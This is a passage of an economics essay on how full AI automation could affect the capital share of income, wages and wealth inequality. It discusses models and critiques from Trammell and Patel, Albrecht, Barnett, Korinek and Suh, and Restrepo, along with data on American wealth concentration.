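The returns are before wear and tear, and they start unrealistically high because the example begins with capital worth only one year of output.

If owners' capital grows 100-fold and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, their combined income falls to about a forty-fifth of its starting level. At an elasticity of 2, the same growth in capital raises their income 40-fold. Workers' income also rises, about fourfold, even though their share of total income shrinks.

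Even at an elasticity of 2, the owners' share of income approaches 100% only after a great deal of saving. Capital per worker would take about 156 years to rise 100-fold if it grew by 3% a year, and 48 years if it grew by 10%. For owners to receive 99% of income, it would have to rise almost 40,000-fold. How close the share gets to 100% therefore depends on how long people keep adding capital.

### Where saving would stop

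The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that owners would receive nearly all income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that AI may make capital easier to substitute for labour and that the owners' share may rise a long way, but he distinguishes a share that rises from 30% to 70% and stays there from one that approaches 100%. He thinks the share could reach 100% only if machines and people were perfectly interchangeable or capital grew without limit.

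Capital can grow without limit only if its return stays high enough for people to keep adding to it. The return has to cover depreciation, which is the value machines lose each year, plus compensation for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5% a year. If the return on the next machine falls below that sum, people replace worn-out machines but stop adding more. Albrecht compares capital to water in a leaky bucket, which leaks faster as it fills until the leak equals what people pour in.

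With an elasticity of 2, the return in the example is 1/9 + 2/(9√k). As capital accumulates, the second term approaches zero, so the return never falls below 1/9, or about 11%.

This floor is what machines can produce without any people. Under the formula, if all the workers left, each unit of capital would still produce one-ninth of a unit a year, so nine machines could build a tenth every year. There is no floor at an elasticity of 1 or less, because machines then produce nothing without workers.

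Suppose machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want 4% a year for waiting. The required return is 9%, which is below the floor, so saving never stops and the owners' share rises towards 100%. If better models arrive so quickly that machines lose 15% a year, the required return is 19%. Saving then stops at about 7.9 units of capital per worker, and the owners' share settles at about 58%. This is close to the 55% that owners receive by 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues. With an elasticity of 0.5, saving would stop at about 2.4 units even if the required return were 9%, and the owners' share would be only 17%.

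Albrecht thinks fast obsolescence is likely. A working chip can lose most of its value when a better one comes out, and Albrecht considers a loss of 30% a year plausible for advanced AI hardware. Savers also require 3% a year for waiting, so the hardware would have to return 33%. With a required return that high, people in the example would hardly save at all.

Trammell and Patel also cite the 30% depreciation figure for chips, compared with a traditional 5 to 10% for equipment in general, and expect depreciation to rise. They acknowledge in a footnote that machines must be able to multiply faster than they wear out. But they expect returns under full automation to be far higher than today's, and use 100% a year in one illustration. The theory doesn't determine the rate of return, which depends on how quickly a robot factory could build another.

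Obsolescence is also a weaker obstacle than ordinary wear. Last year's chip loses value because this year's does more for the same money, so the same savings buy more computing power. If better designs doubled what each unit of capital contributes, the floor in the example would rise from 11% to 22%, and a required return of 19% would no longer stop anyone from saving. Albrecht recognises that technical progress makes old capital obsolete but also makes new capital more productive, and that the outcome depends on which effect is larger. An example with faster obsolescence and a fixed floor includes only the first effect.

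Albrecht's other obstacle is a shortage of something robots cannot make, such as land. Natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income today. Trammell and Patel think this share could stay low for a long time, but they expect it to rise to 100% eventually if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Such a shortage would limit the number of robots, but much of the income would move to landowners, who also own capital in the broad sense, so people living on wages would gain little.

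Even if capital were a perfect substitute for labour, the owners' share would depend on how much capital there was. Albrecht writes that labour would then be worthless regardless of the amount of capital, but in the formula perfect substitutes give an output of K/3 + 2L/3, so each worker always adds two-thirds of a unit. The owners' share rises from 33% to 98% only because capital per worker rises 100-fold. If robots and people do exactly the same work, a person's work still earns as much as a robot's, and labour's share becomes tiny because there are so many robots.

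### Conditions for owners to receive everything

Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, use "capital dominance" to mean that all national income goes to the owners of capital. They study an economy that gets ever closer to automating every task, while ordinary economic forces still set wages and the return on capital. In their model, full automation leads to capital dominance only if a further condition holds, which they derive from how those forces interact. In the worked example, the condition is that machines working alone earn a higher return than savers require.

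Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, list conditions that together would drive labour's share of income to zero. The first is that people can multiply their machines more readily than their own skills, as when a factory owner can buy a second factory but a surgeon can't buy a second pair of hands. Automation must also be technically possible in every sector, and robots must be able to reproduce themselves without too much human help.

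The remaining two conditions are about preferences. People must be patient enough, or care enough about later generations, to keep saving. As they grow richer, they must also not shift a growing share of their spending to things that need human labour. Ray and Mookherjee present the list as sufficient, so labour's share could also vanish in other ways.

The list separates two disagreements that people often treat as one. Albrecht and Trammell disagree mainly about technology: how fast machines can copy themselves, how fast they become obsolete, and what else might run short. Even if they agreed on all of this, they could still disagree with someone who thinks rich people will always want human teachers and musicians.

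A measured elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1 may mean that machines still need workers, or that people want additional machine-made goods less. Better robots would solve only the first problem. Albrecht notes that the trillionth computer chip may work as well as the first and still earn less because customers don't want it as much.

### Krier's and Mowshowitz's doubts about the model

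Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, also objected to the essay. Albrecht reports that Krier reached much the same conclusion, that Trammell and Patel are describing a "knife-edge", an outcome that a slight change in the assumptions would remove. This seems too strong, because in the worked example owners end up with everything at any required return below 11%. It is reasonable to doubt that returns will stay above the required level, but there is a wide range in which they would.

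Krier's broader doubt is harder to answer. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that long-range predictions like this one need many assumptions, and that changing any one of them can change the result. People tend to find a detailed story convincing even though every detail makes it less likely. If a forecast needs five independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. Krier still finds such predictions useful for widening the range of possibilities, but rarely firm enough to act on. The same doubt applies to comfortable forecasts, such as labour keeping 60% of income through full automation, because they also need assumptions about taste, saving and technology.

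Krier had separately built a tool to demonstrate comparative advantage. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the tool shows that people would still have something useful to do even if AI were much better than them at everything. A machine that is a thousand times better than a person at research and twice as good at gardening is best used for research, which leaves the gardening to the person. Krier acknowledged that this isn't enough to ensure that people flourish.

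It also doesn't contradict Trammell, because people can have useful work and still receive almost none of the world's income. Trammell compares humans to Italians, who earn more by trading with other countries than they would alone, but still earn far less than the rest of the world combined. If there were 1,000 robots for every person, and each robot produced and earned as much as a person, labour's share of income would be about 0.1%.

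Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion follows easily from the premises but finds the premises unbelievable. He lists several that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Humans have to remain the main owners of capital, even though AI systems would be better at investing. They have to keep making sensible decisions in a world they no longer understand. Courts or governments have to respect property on any scale, up to whole galaxies. If the first premise fails, AI systems would own some of the capital, so human owners could receive very little even if capital received 100% of income.

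Mowshowitz also saw no point in Albrecht's question of how easily capital replaces labour, since under full automation it would already have replaced all of it. He is right if human work is worth nothing, because capital would then receive all income however quickly it wore out. But if human work is still worth something, the owners' share depends on how much capital there is for each person, and depreciation limits that amount. Albrecht's analysis is also more useful for the decades before full automation, when people would still earn wages and the capital share might be 50 or 70%.

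### Paying for the human touch

Even if robots could do everything, people would still want to hear a human sing. If customers value the person as part of the product, no machine can supply quite the same thing. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, explained how this preference could make his own forecast wrong.

He imagines people whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ), where K is now the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L the amount of human service. They don't care very much about human service, which can add at most one point to their satisfaction, while machine-made goods can add up to ten.

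Market prices reflect how much people want one more unit of each thing. If everyone has one unit of human service and one unit of machine-made goods, 91% of their spending goes to capital. If human service stays at one unit, that share falls to 48% with five units of machine-made goods. With ten, it is about 1%, because another machine-made item is then almost worthless to them, while human service is as scarce as before. Labour then receives nearly all income, even though people could live very well without human service.

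Labour can keep its share of income even when robots build all the robots. Trammell argues that standard growth models tend to miss this because they treat everything produced as a single quantity, output, which people can either consume or turn into machines. In such a model, labour can keep its share only if it is also needed to make the machines. In a model that separates machines from consumer goods, robots can multiply freely while people spend most of their money on things that need human labour, such as concerts.

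Trammell still expects labour's share to fall, mainly because machines would make new kinds of goods, so people wouldn't be choosing between a concert and more of what they already had. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with cars and phones.

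He finds the same pattern in soft drinks. The Coca-Cola Company can limit the supply of Coke to whatever makes the most profit, which workers as a whole cannot do with their labour. But the original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, because other companies kept inventing alternatives. This is a good argument against expecting any one product to dominate, but it applies less clearly to people, since a customer who wants comfort from another human may not accept any new drink, game or robot instead.

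Services provided by people also take time to enjoy. Someone who spends an evening at a concert can't spend it on anything else, so if machines offer something far more exciting, people might skip the concert even if it were free. Similarly, most people today wouldn't go back to travelling by horse even if they were given a horse.

Human labour would not be the only scarce thing. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products can't be multiplied as robots can, and their owners could collect the money that people no longer spend on ordinary goods. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%, while mining alone makes up 1.2%. Some spending on machines may also never lose its appeal, such as spending on weapons, where the aim is to have more than an opponent, or on a longer life.

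Trammell's best evidence is a study by Hubmer, which divided American spending into 362 kinds of goods and found that richer people spend a larger fraction of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to make. Machines have also become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have helped workers, but labour's share of income fell because businesses kept finding new uses for capital. AI that can invent products would probably make such uses easier to find.

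Imas gives more weight to demand for human work. He thinks most of it would be for ordinary jobs in which it matters that a person does one part, and that concerts are the wrong example. An AI could read a patient's scans, choose the treatment and deal with the insurer, and the patient might still pay more to hear the diagnosis from a doctor. Imas calls this kind of work the "relational sector".

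Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Imas takes this to mean that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The experiment shows that the preference exists, but only for one object at today's incomes, so we can't infer from it how people would divide their spending if machines also offered cures for ageing and entertainment nobody has imagined yet.

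In *AI and the Human Condition*, his reply to the essay, Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery also appealed to human preferences, but admitted that his hopes for his own work might be wishful thinking. Imas is cautious because, he says, economists can't predict whether labour's share will hold up without data on how much people would pay to keep a human in each kind of job, which nobody has measured. He has also distinguished his question from Trammell's. Imas asks how spending moves between sectors in rich economies, while Trammell asks where the labour share ends up as capital keeps accumulating.

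The history of computing doesn't settle whether people would tire of what machines make. Patel pointed out that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillion-fold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell's gloomy version of Moore's law is that the value of a computation halves every 18 months. But by June 2026 an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. Much better chips had come out since, but better AI models had made the old ones more useful.

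Most people's preferences might also not determine the capital share. Suppose one person is satisfied with a comfortable life and human company, and another wants to build data centres and explore space without end. The second will save more, and if robots do the building, very little of that investment will go to workers. Trammell argues that people like the second would eventually own most of the wealth, so their preferences would set the capital share for the whole economy. Imas replies that if people tired of machine-made goods, the return on capital would fall and the rich would have less reason to save. A lower return would discourage people who save in order to spend more later, but it would have much less effect on those who want the data centres and rockets for their own sake.

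## Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

People who own nothing but their labour can do well on a shrinking share of income if total income grows fast enough. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues drew up for 2030, labour's share of American income falls by a quarter but AI makes the economy about a third larger, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average American wages while lowering labour's share, because capital is so plentiful relative to labour. Wages in some sectors could still fall. So we can't tell from the labour share alone whether people without property could live on their pay.

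### More AI workers than tools

The best-known argument that wages could fall below the cost of living is Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work and any new jobs that appear. Barnett counts AI workers as labour, unlike Trammell and Patel, who count robots as capital. He uses "capital" to mean the factories, roads and other equipment that workers use.

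He uses a standard formula for output. With a capital exponent of 1/3, it is:

Y = A × L²ᐟ³ × K¹ᐟ³

Here L is the number of workers, human and artificial, K is their equipment and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker, which is ⅔ × A × (K/L)¹ᐟ³. Wages therefore depend only on technology and the amount of equipment per worker.

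Suppose AI makes the effective workforce eight times larger while the amount of equipment stays the same. Each worker then has an eighth as much equipment. Wages in this example are proportional to the cube root of equipment per worker, so they halve. If the equipment also grows eightfold, wages don't change. In both cases, human workers' share of income falls from 67% to 8%.

Barnett thinks AI workers could multiply faster than equipment. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and slow permitting. But he accepts that AI would also help people build equipment and improve technology. In the example, doubling A would be enough to restore wages.

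If AI workers were plentiful and factories scarce, investors would also build more factories, because factories would earn the higher return. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, found that if nothing else is scarce, investors divide their money between robots and equipment until both earn the same return. With an exponent of 1/3 on equipment, every worker, human or robot, ends up with equipment worth half the price of a robot.

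If each worker today has $100,000 of equipment, a robot that costs $200,000 leaves wages unchanged. A robot that costs $25,000 leads investors to provide only $12,500 of equipment per worker, which halves wages. In the long run, wages depend on how much robots cost to build, not on how many there are. If robots were very expensive, wages would be higher than today, because people would accumulate a lot of ordinary equipment before robots were worth buying.

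Trammell disputes the common view that nobody would hire a person at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that a kilowatt-hour would then be very valuable, and power companies could charge accordingly. His argument holds for the economy as a whole, but not for a single occupation that robots enter before the others. He also says wages could fall towards zero without any shortage if machines working alone became so productive that investors moved their capital out of the tools that people use.

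Korinek and colleagues tested how much a shortage of capital could affect wages by 2030. In their extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% higher than it would have been without AI. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage ends up 9.2% lower. If investors supply as much capital as anyone wants at today's return, it ends up 30.1% higher. So Barnett is right that slow investment can turn a gain for workers into a loss, but none of these wages is close to subsistence. The model also assumes that people still do physical work. Wages in office and professional jobs end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 34% higher.

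Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, disagree with Barnett about what would be scarce. They expect software to multiply fastest and the supply of computers and robots to limit it. Manual workers might then gain for a while, since machines may take longer to replace manual work than mental work.

According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages only if it replaces labour more easily than any existing estimate suggests. With a capital exponent of 1/3, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour would have to exceed 3. This is reassuring if AI still requires human labour, but Barnett assumes that AI can replace workers completely, which makes the elasticity infinite.

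### Land, food and energy

Barnett expects a growing population of AI workers to eventually push wages down to near subsistence, because people can build more robots and factories but not much more land. Human population growth had a similar effect for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. Populations grew until farmland was scarce, and wages stayed near subsistence because technology improved too slowly to make up for the scarcity.

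Suppose landowners always receive 5% of income and technology stands still. If everything except land grows a millionfold, including the number of workers, output grows only about 500,000-fold. Output per worker therefore halves, as do wages measured in ordinary goods. Rents rise with output, so each hectare costs about 500,000 times as much to rent, and the area a worker can rent with their wage shrinks a millionfold. Someone whose yearly pay once rented 160 hectares of farmland could now rent 1.6 square metres, slightly less than the area of a single bed.

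What a worker can still afford depends on how much of a product's cost is land:

| Land's share of the product's cost | Amount a wage buys, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0% | The same |
| 5% | One half |
| 20% | One sixteenth |
| 50% | One thousandth |
| 100% | One millionth |

This is why people's ability to live on their wages depends on food, housing and energy. Crops, homes and solar panels all need land. Workers in this economy might easily afford films and software but not enough food, which films and software can't replace.

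The labour share matters when people need land. If workers receive 60% of income and landowners 5%, workers earn twelve times the rent on all the world's land. If the workers' share falls to 0.5% while the landowners' stays at 5%, workers can rent only a tenth of the land, however large the economy has become.

AI also removes the old floor under wages. When pay fell below subsistence in the past, people starved, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. An AI worker can keep running as long as it earns its running costs, much like the copied minds in Hanson's scenario. Barnett thinks these costs could be well below a human's, since people get tired, forget things and did not evolve for office work. The owner of a data centre could then outbid a farmer for the same field.

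Better technology could prevent this for a long time. In the example, doubling productivity would restore the amount of ordinary goods that wages can buy. If land makes up 20% of a product's cost, the same recovery would take a sixteenfold improvement. Ways of growing food on less land would therefore help workers far more than better robots would.

Barnett replies that technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing about the very distant future but is little help in predicting this century. Barnett's own guess, which doesn't come from the formula, is that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. A millionfold expansion would take about 83 years at 18% a year and more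 than 460 years at 3%, so for land to become this scarce by 2125, growth would have to be extraordinarily fast for most of the time until then.

### Wages that rise before they collapse

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how wages might change on the way to full automation. Korinek presented the work in *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides for the Joint Vienna Institute. In the model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing they require, starting with the least.

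Early automation is good for workers because machines produce more and people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, which become more valuable. But as machines take over nearly everything, too many people compete for the few tasks that remain. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour. Wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines do 91%. Workers there could have decades of rising pay and little warning of the fall.

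Wages also depend on how quickly people build new machines. If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, investment keeps up, and wages and output both grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before then. If machines reach that point in only five years, wages collapse after about three. If AI takes over many tasks in a burst but a long tail of difficult ones remains, wages also collapse, but they begin to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

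Even the wage collapse doesn't necessarily push people below subsistence. With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, the wage settles at about 36% of its starting level. An American who earned $60,000 would then earn about $21,000. That would be disastrous for someone with a mortgage, but it is well above starvation level. Trammell objects that this final level depends on an arbitrary choice about how to extend today's formula to machines that replace people completely, and he says Korinek agreed that nothing in particular justifies that choice. The rise and fall in wages are therefore more believable than the level at which they settle.

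When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as land, with 10% of income going to its owners, wages peak after about ten years even if automation is slow. When they let AI speed up research instead, wages recover after the collapse and then grow faster and faster. They consider both effects likely but did not combine them in one model, so their results don't show which would be stronger. They also find that a government could keep wages growing by holding automation back, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

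Newer papers make a wage collapse look less inevitable. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income can hold up even as the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, if technology makes people productive enough at those tasks or capital grows fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as data accumulate. In that model, wages grow without limit if one task can replace another easily enough. If tasks depend on one another, the economy has to do more work for which data are scarce, such as the work people do, and wages stagnate. Even if wages stagnated while the economy boomed, people could still pay for food unless its price rose.

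### What it would cost to replace a person

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages than Barnett, though he also expects labour's share of income to fall to zero. He assumes that AI can eventually do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing but is never free.

If replacing a nurse for an hour takes computing power that could earn $40 elsewhere, employers won't pay a nurse more than $40 an hour. Pay also won't fall below $40 if both machines and people do the same nursing, because hiring the nurse frees $40 worth of computing for other uses. If the economy then grows a thousandfold, the nurse still earns $40, so human pay stops growing with the economy but doesn't disappear.

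Restrepo expects machines to take over all "bottleneck work", meaning the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, growing food and doing science. He suggests that people may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality, crafts, design and perhaps academic economics. Fortune (2026) summarised his view as most jobs being too unimportant to automate. This gives workers some security, but not high pay, because employers leave these jobs to people who cost less than the computing would.

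Restrepo also argues that wages as a whole can't fall below their level before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they produced things in the old way and earned the old wages. In an efficient market, nobody could gain by moving them, so they must already earn at least that much outside the zone.

The argument fails if the zone needs land, because its farmers would have to pay the same rents as data centre owners. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labour, but tenants would not receive those rents.

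In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy without any automation. Wages today already include the benefits of computers and other machines, so workers could lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation even if his proof is correct. Thompson and his co-authors also doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has. If it grew slowly, people would remain cheaper than machines at many jobs for decades.

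Individual workers could lose badly even if the average wage did not fall. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on which parts of a job machines take over. Accounting software did the simple parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid, but fewer people could do it. Inventory systems did the difficult parts of warehouse work, which created more jobs at lower pay. In Restrepo's model, the sharpest losses come when computing power is plentiful and a better AI method suddenly makes it possible to automate a worker's last protected task. The worker's wage then drops at once to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

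Restrepo's limit on pay doesn't apply where customers insist on a human worker. He thinks this is rarer than people suppose, since few parents would turn down a far better AI doctor for their sick child just because it lacked a human touch. Thompson and colleagues give athletes as a counterexample, because people watch sport to see humans struggle, which computing can't provide.

Even a small demand for human services could support high wages. If the economy grew 100-fold and people spent 1% of their income on these services, workers would together earn as much as the whole economy produces today. That is two-thirds more than American workers would earn from a 60% share of today's output. But the money would have to reach ordinary people. Sports fans, for example, mostly pay to watch the best athletes, so millions of displaced drivers could not all earn a living as athletes.

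### Comparative advantage and the fate of horses

Economists often answer fears about automation by appealing to comparative advantage. In Krier's example, machines do research while people do the gardening. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of the argument in which humans are to AI as ants are to humans. Even a vastly superior being might trade with ants, because its time is valuable.

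Barnett answers that comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain from trade, and the weaker side may still earn too little to eat. Suppose a machine gardens twice as fast as a person. A human gardener then can't charge more than half of what the machine rents for. While machines are scarce and busy with valuable research, one might rent for $1,000 a day, and a gardener could charge up to $500. As machines multiply, the rent falls and some are used for gardening too. Once a machine rents for $10 a day, a human gardener can't charge more than $5. Restrepo points out that this is consistent with the theory of trade. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices.

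The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in the 1980s. Railways at first gave horses more work carrying goods to and from stations, but then engines became small enough to power carts and ploughs. There was still some price at which a horse was worth hiring, as comparative advantage implies, but for most horses that price no longer covered feed and a stable, so their owners stopped breeding them.

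The comparison with horses shows that useful work can pay less than it costs to stay alive, but it is less useful as a forecast. Unlike horses, people can own land, and some customers may pay extra for human company. People with enough land could feed themselves even if nobody hired them. Barnett himself expects most people to live comfortably on investments, state payments and charity after their wages collapse. People who start with only their labour would have no investments, so they would depend on state payments and charity.

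## Which owners would pull ahead

When capital's share of income rises, the effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital. If everyone owned an equal amount, everyone would receive the same income from it, however large capital's share became. Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, contrasts this with "new capitalism", in which a rising capital share raises the Gini coefficient almost directly.

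Trammell and Patel estimate that if nearly all American income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, higher than any country has recorded. They expect an even higher figure because rich and poor people own different assets.

### What Americans own

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorest half, about half of their wealth is real estate, usually the home they live in.

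A cheap house would gain little from automation. It doesn't help anyone make chips, robots or electricity, and people rich enough to bid for the best beaches won't want an ordinary house near Kansas City. Most of its price comes from the building and from being near other people. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. So even if land became as scarce as Barnett expects, a typical homeowner would have very little of it. Owning a home would save someone without wages from paying rent, but they would still fall behind shareholders.

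Shares are much more concentrated than wealth as a whole. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of households owned 54% of the public shares held by American households, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. This gives a Gini coefficient of 0.9 if everyone within each group owns the same amount, and Trammell and Patel think the true figure is well above that. *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) compares the top 1% with the entire bottom half. Since the bottom half has fifty times as many households, the average household in the top 1% owns about 4,400 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half.

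The top 1%'s share of total U.S. household wealth is also at a record. They hold 32.5%, the highest share in Federal Reserve data going back to 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3%, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The very richest are also pulling away from other rich people. *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026) found that the top 0.1% held about $28 trillion in June 2026, $14.5 trillion more than at the end of 2019, which is growth of about 12% a year. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rest of the top 1% gained 68%, or about 8% a year. The members of these groups change, so the figures don't show that the same families stayed ahead.

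Ensign and Lahart also found that the bottom half's wealth grew faster in percentage terms than any other group's, thanks to rising house prices and pandemic relief. But it still totaled only about $4 trillion, less than a third of what the top 0.1% had gained. Some of the improvement may already have been lost. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) reports that median wealth in the poorest quarter fell by 56%, based on tables in the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), which covers only the later years. A fall that large may be a small sum in dollars for families who own almost nothing.

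### Small differences in growth

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, their shares of total wealth would stop changing. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might then settle at about 0.95. For the Gini to rise further, some fortunes must grow faster than others.

Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of the income, so their fortune grows only 8% a year. The first fortune is 6.3 times as large as the second after 100 years, and 39 times after 200. If investments in machines returned 100% a year, as in one of Trammell and Patel's illustrations, the same spending habits would produce a 6.3-fold gap in about 17 years.

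Piketty thought the rich save more because they need to spend less of their income on necessities, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, since people with very high incomes also save more than people with merely high ones. They argue that the reason hardly matters, because once most income comes from capital, people who keep saving more than others will eventually be among the richest. But thrift would not help people who start with nothing unless someone gives them an income.

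Large investors have also earned higher returns. Piketty found that American universities that started with larger endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. The cost of good investment advice doesn't rise in proportion to the money invested. A research team that costs $1 million a year would use up a 10% return on a $10 million fortune, but only a thousandth of the same return on $10 billion.

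AI could shrink this advantage by making good advice cheap. Trammell and Patel expect personal genius at investing to stop mattering, because everyone who spends the same amount on AI advice will get equally good advice. Rich people could still spend more on it. AI might also make it easier to pool many people's small savings and invest them as a large investor would. Trammell and Patel call the outcome a race and think the advantage is unlikely to vanish entirely.

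### Companies that small savers can't buy

Some investments are closed to small savers whatever advice they get. Much of each year's economic growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from established ones. Most of these firms are private while they are growing this fast, so only the founders, early employees and a few large investors own them. Trammell and Patel wrote at the end of 2025 that the sultan of Oman could buy shares directly in the AI company xAI, but an American retirement account couldn't.

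In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in assets that are hard for outsiders to judge, such as unfinished technology. Large investors can send experts to examine the technology in confidence, but small investors can't, so they will pay less for the shares to allow for the risk of a bad purchase. Publishing the details would help small investors but also competitors. Companies therefore have less reason to sell shares to the public, and they would have almost none if a few people held nearly all the money.

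The rise to 19% is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because it covers private companies of every kind. Ensign and Lahart describe a typical member of the top 0.1% as someone who owns a lot of car dealerships or lives off an inheritance. Small savers also own parts of some AI startups indirectly, through public companies such as Microsoft, which holds a stake in OpenAI. Early investors in a new industry don't necessarily make the most money from it. Most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, rather than to railway owners.

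Bond and Kremens studied when all income would go to capital. They found that financial frictions, which keep people from borrowing and investing on equal terms, can divide a population into capitalists and workers. For example, if the best investments require at least $1 million and nobody will lend to a person without property, someone with $900,000 can save enough to invest. Someone with $9,000 may never manage it, and will have no hope of doing so if wages fall.

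### Heirs, trusts and foundations

Today most people build wealth by saving part of their wages for retirement. Their savings pay for equipment that makes the next generation of workers more productive, so young people who inherit nothing still benefit through higher pay. Full automation would end that benefit. Trammell and Patel conclude that a child's eventual wealth would then depend on how much the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on, and hardly at all on talent or education.

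Young people could be poor for decades even in rich families, unless their parents passed on their money long before they died. The wealth gap between generations is already widening. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that families headed by someone aged 75 or older were the wealthiest age group in the 2025 Fed survey. Their median wealth rose 37% in three years, while that of the youngest families fell 23%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). Stock prices contributed a lot to this change, so a crash could reverse much of it.

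Dividing a fortune among children would do little to break it up if returns were high. A fortune growing at 10% a year becomes 17 times larger in 30 years, so even if two children split it, each gets almost nine times what their parents started with. Spending is a greater threat, because some heirs have always wasted their inheritance, and in an economy without wages neither they nor their children could earn it back.

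Parents who expect their descendants to spend the family fortune may leave it in a trust that pays them an income but doesn't let them spend the rest. English landowners once used a stricter device, the fee tail, which kept an estate in the family by forbidding heirs to sell it. Most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago, but complex family trusts have since made it easier to restrain heirs. Trammell and Patel expect more owners to do this, perhaps with AI systems that can commit to a policy more firmly than a human trustee. Courts would have to enforce the dead owner's wishes for centuries, and the abolition of the fee tail is a reason to doubt that they would.

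Charitable foundations that spend slowly could also end up owning a great deal. American law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets each year. At a 5% return, a foundation that spends only this minimum doesn't grow. At a 20% return, it grows by 15% a year and doubles every five years.

### Taking the right amount of risk

Two owners who save equally and have the same opportunities can still end up with very different wealth if one takes more risk. The Kelly rule gives the share of one's wealth to stake on a favourable gamble so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If the chance of winning is 60%, the share is 60% − 40%, or 20% of one's current wealth on each bet.

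Suppose several people start with $100, make this bet 100 times, and win 60 times, as one would expect.

| Fraction of wealth staked each time | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|
| 5% | $240 |
| 10% | $450 |
| 20% (the Kelly rule) | $749 |
| 40% | $78 |
| 50% | $3 |

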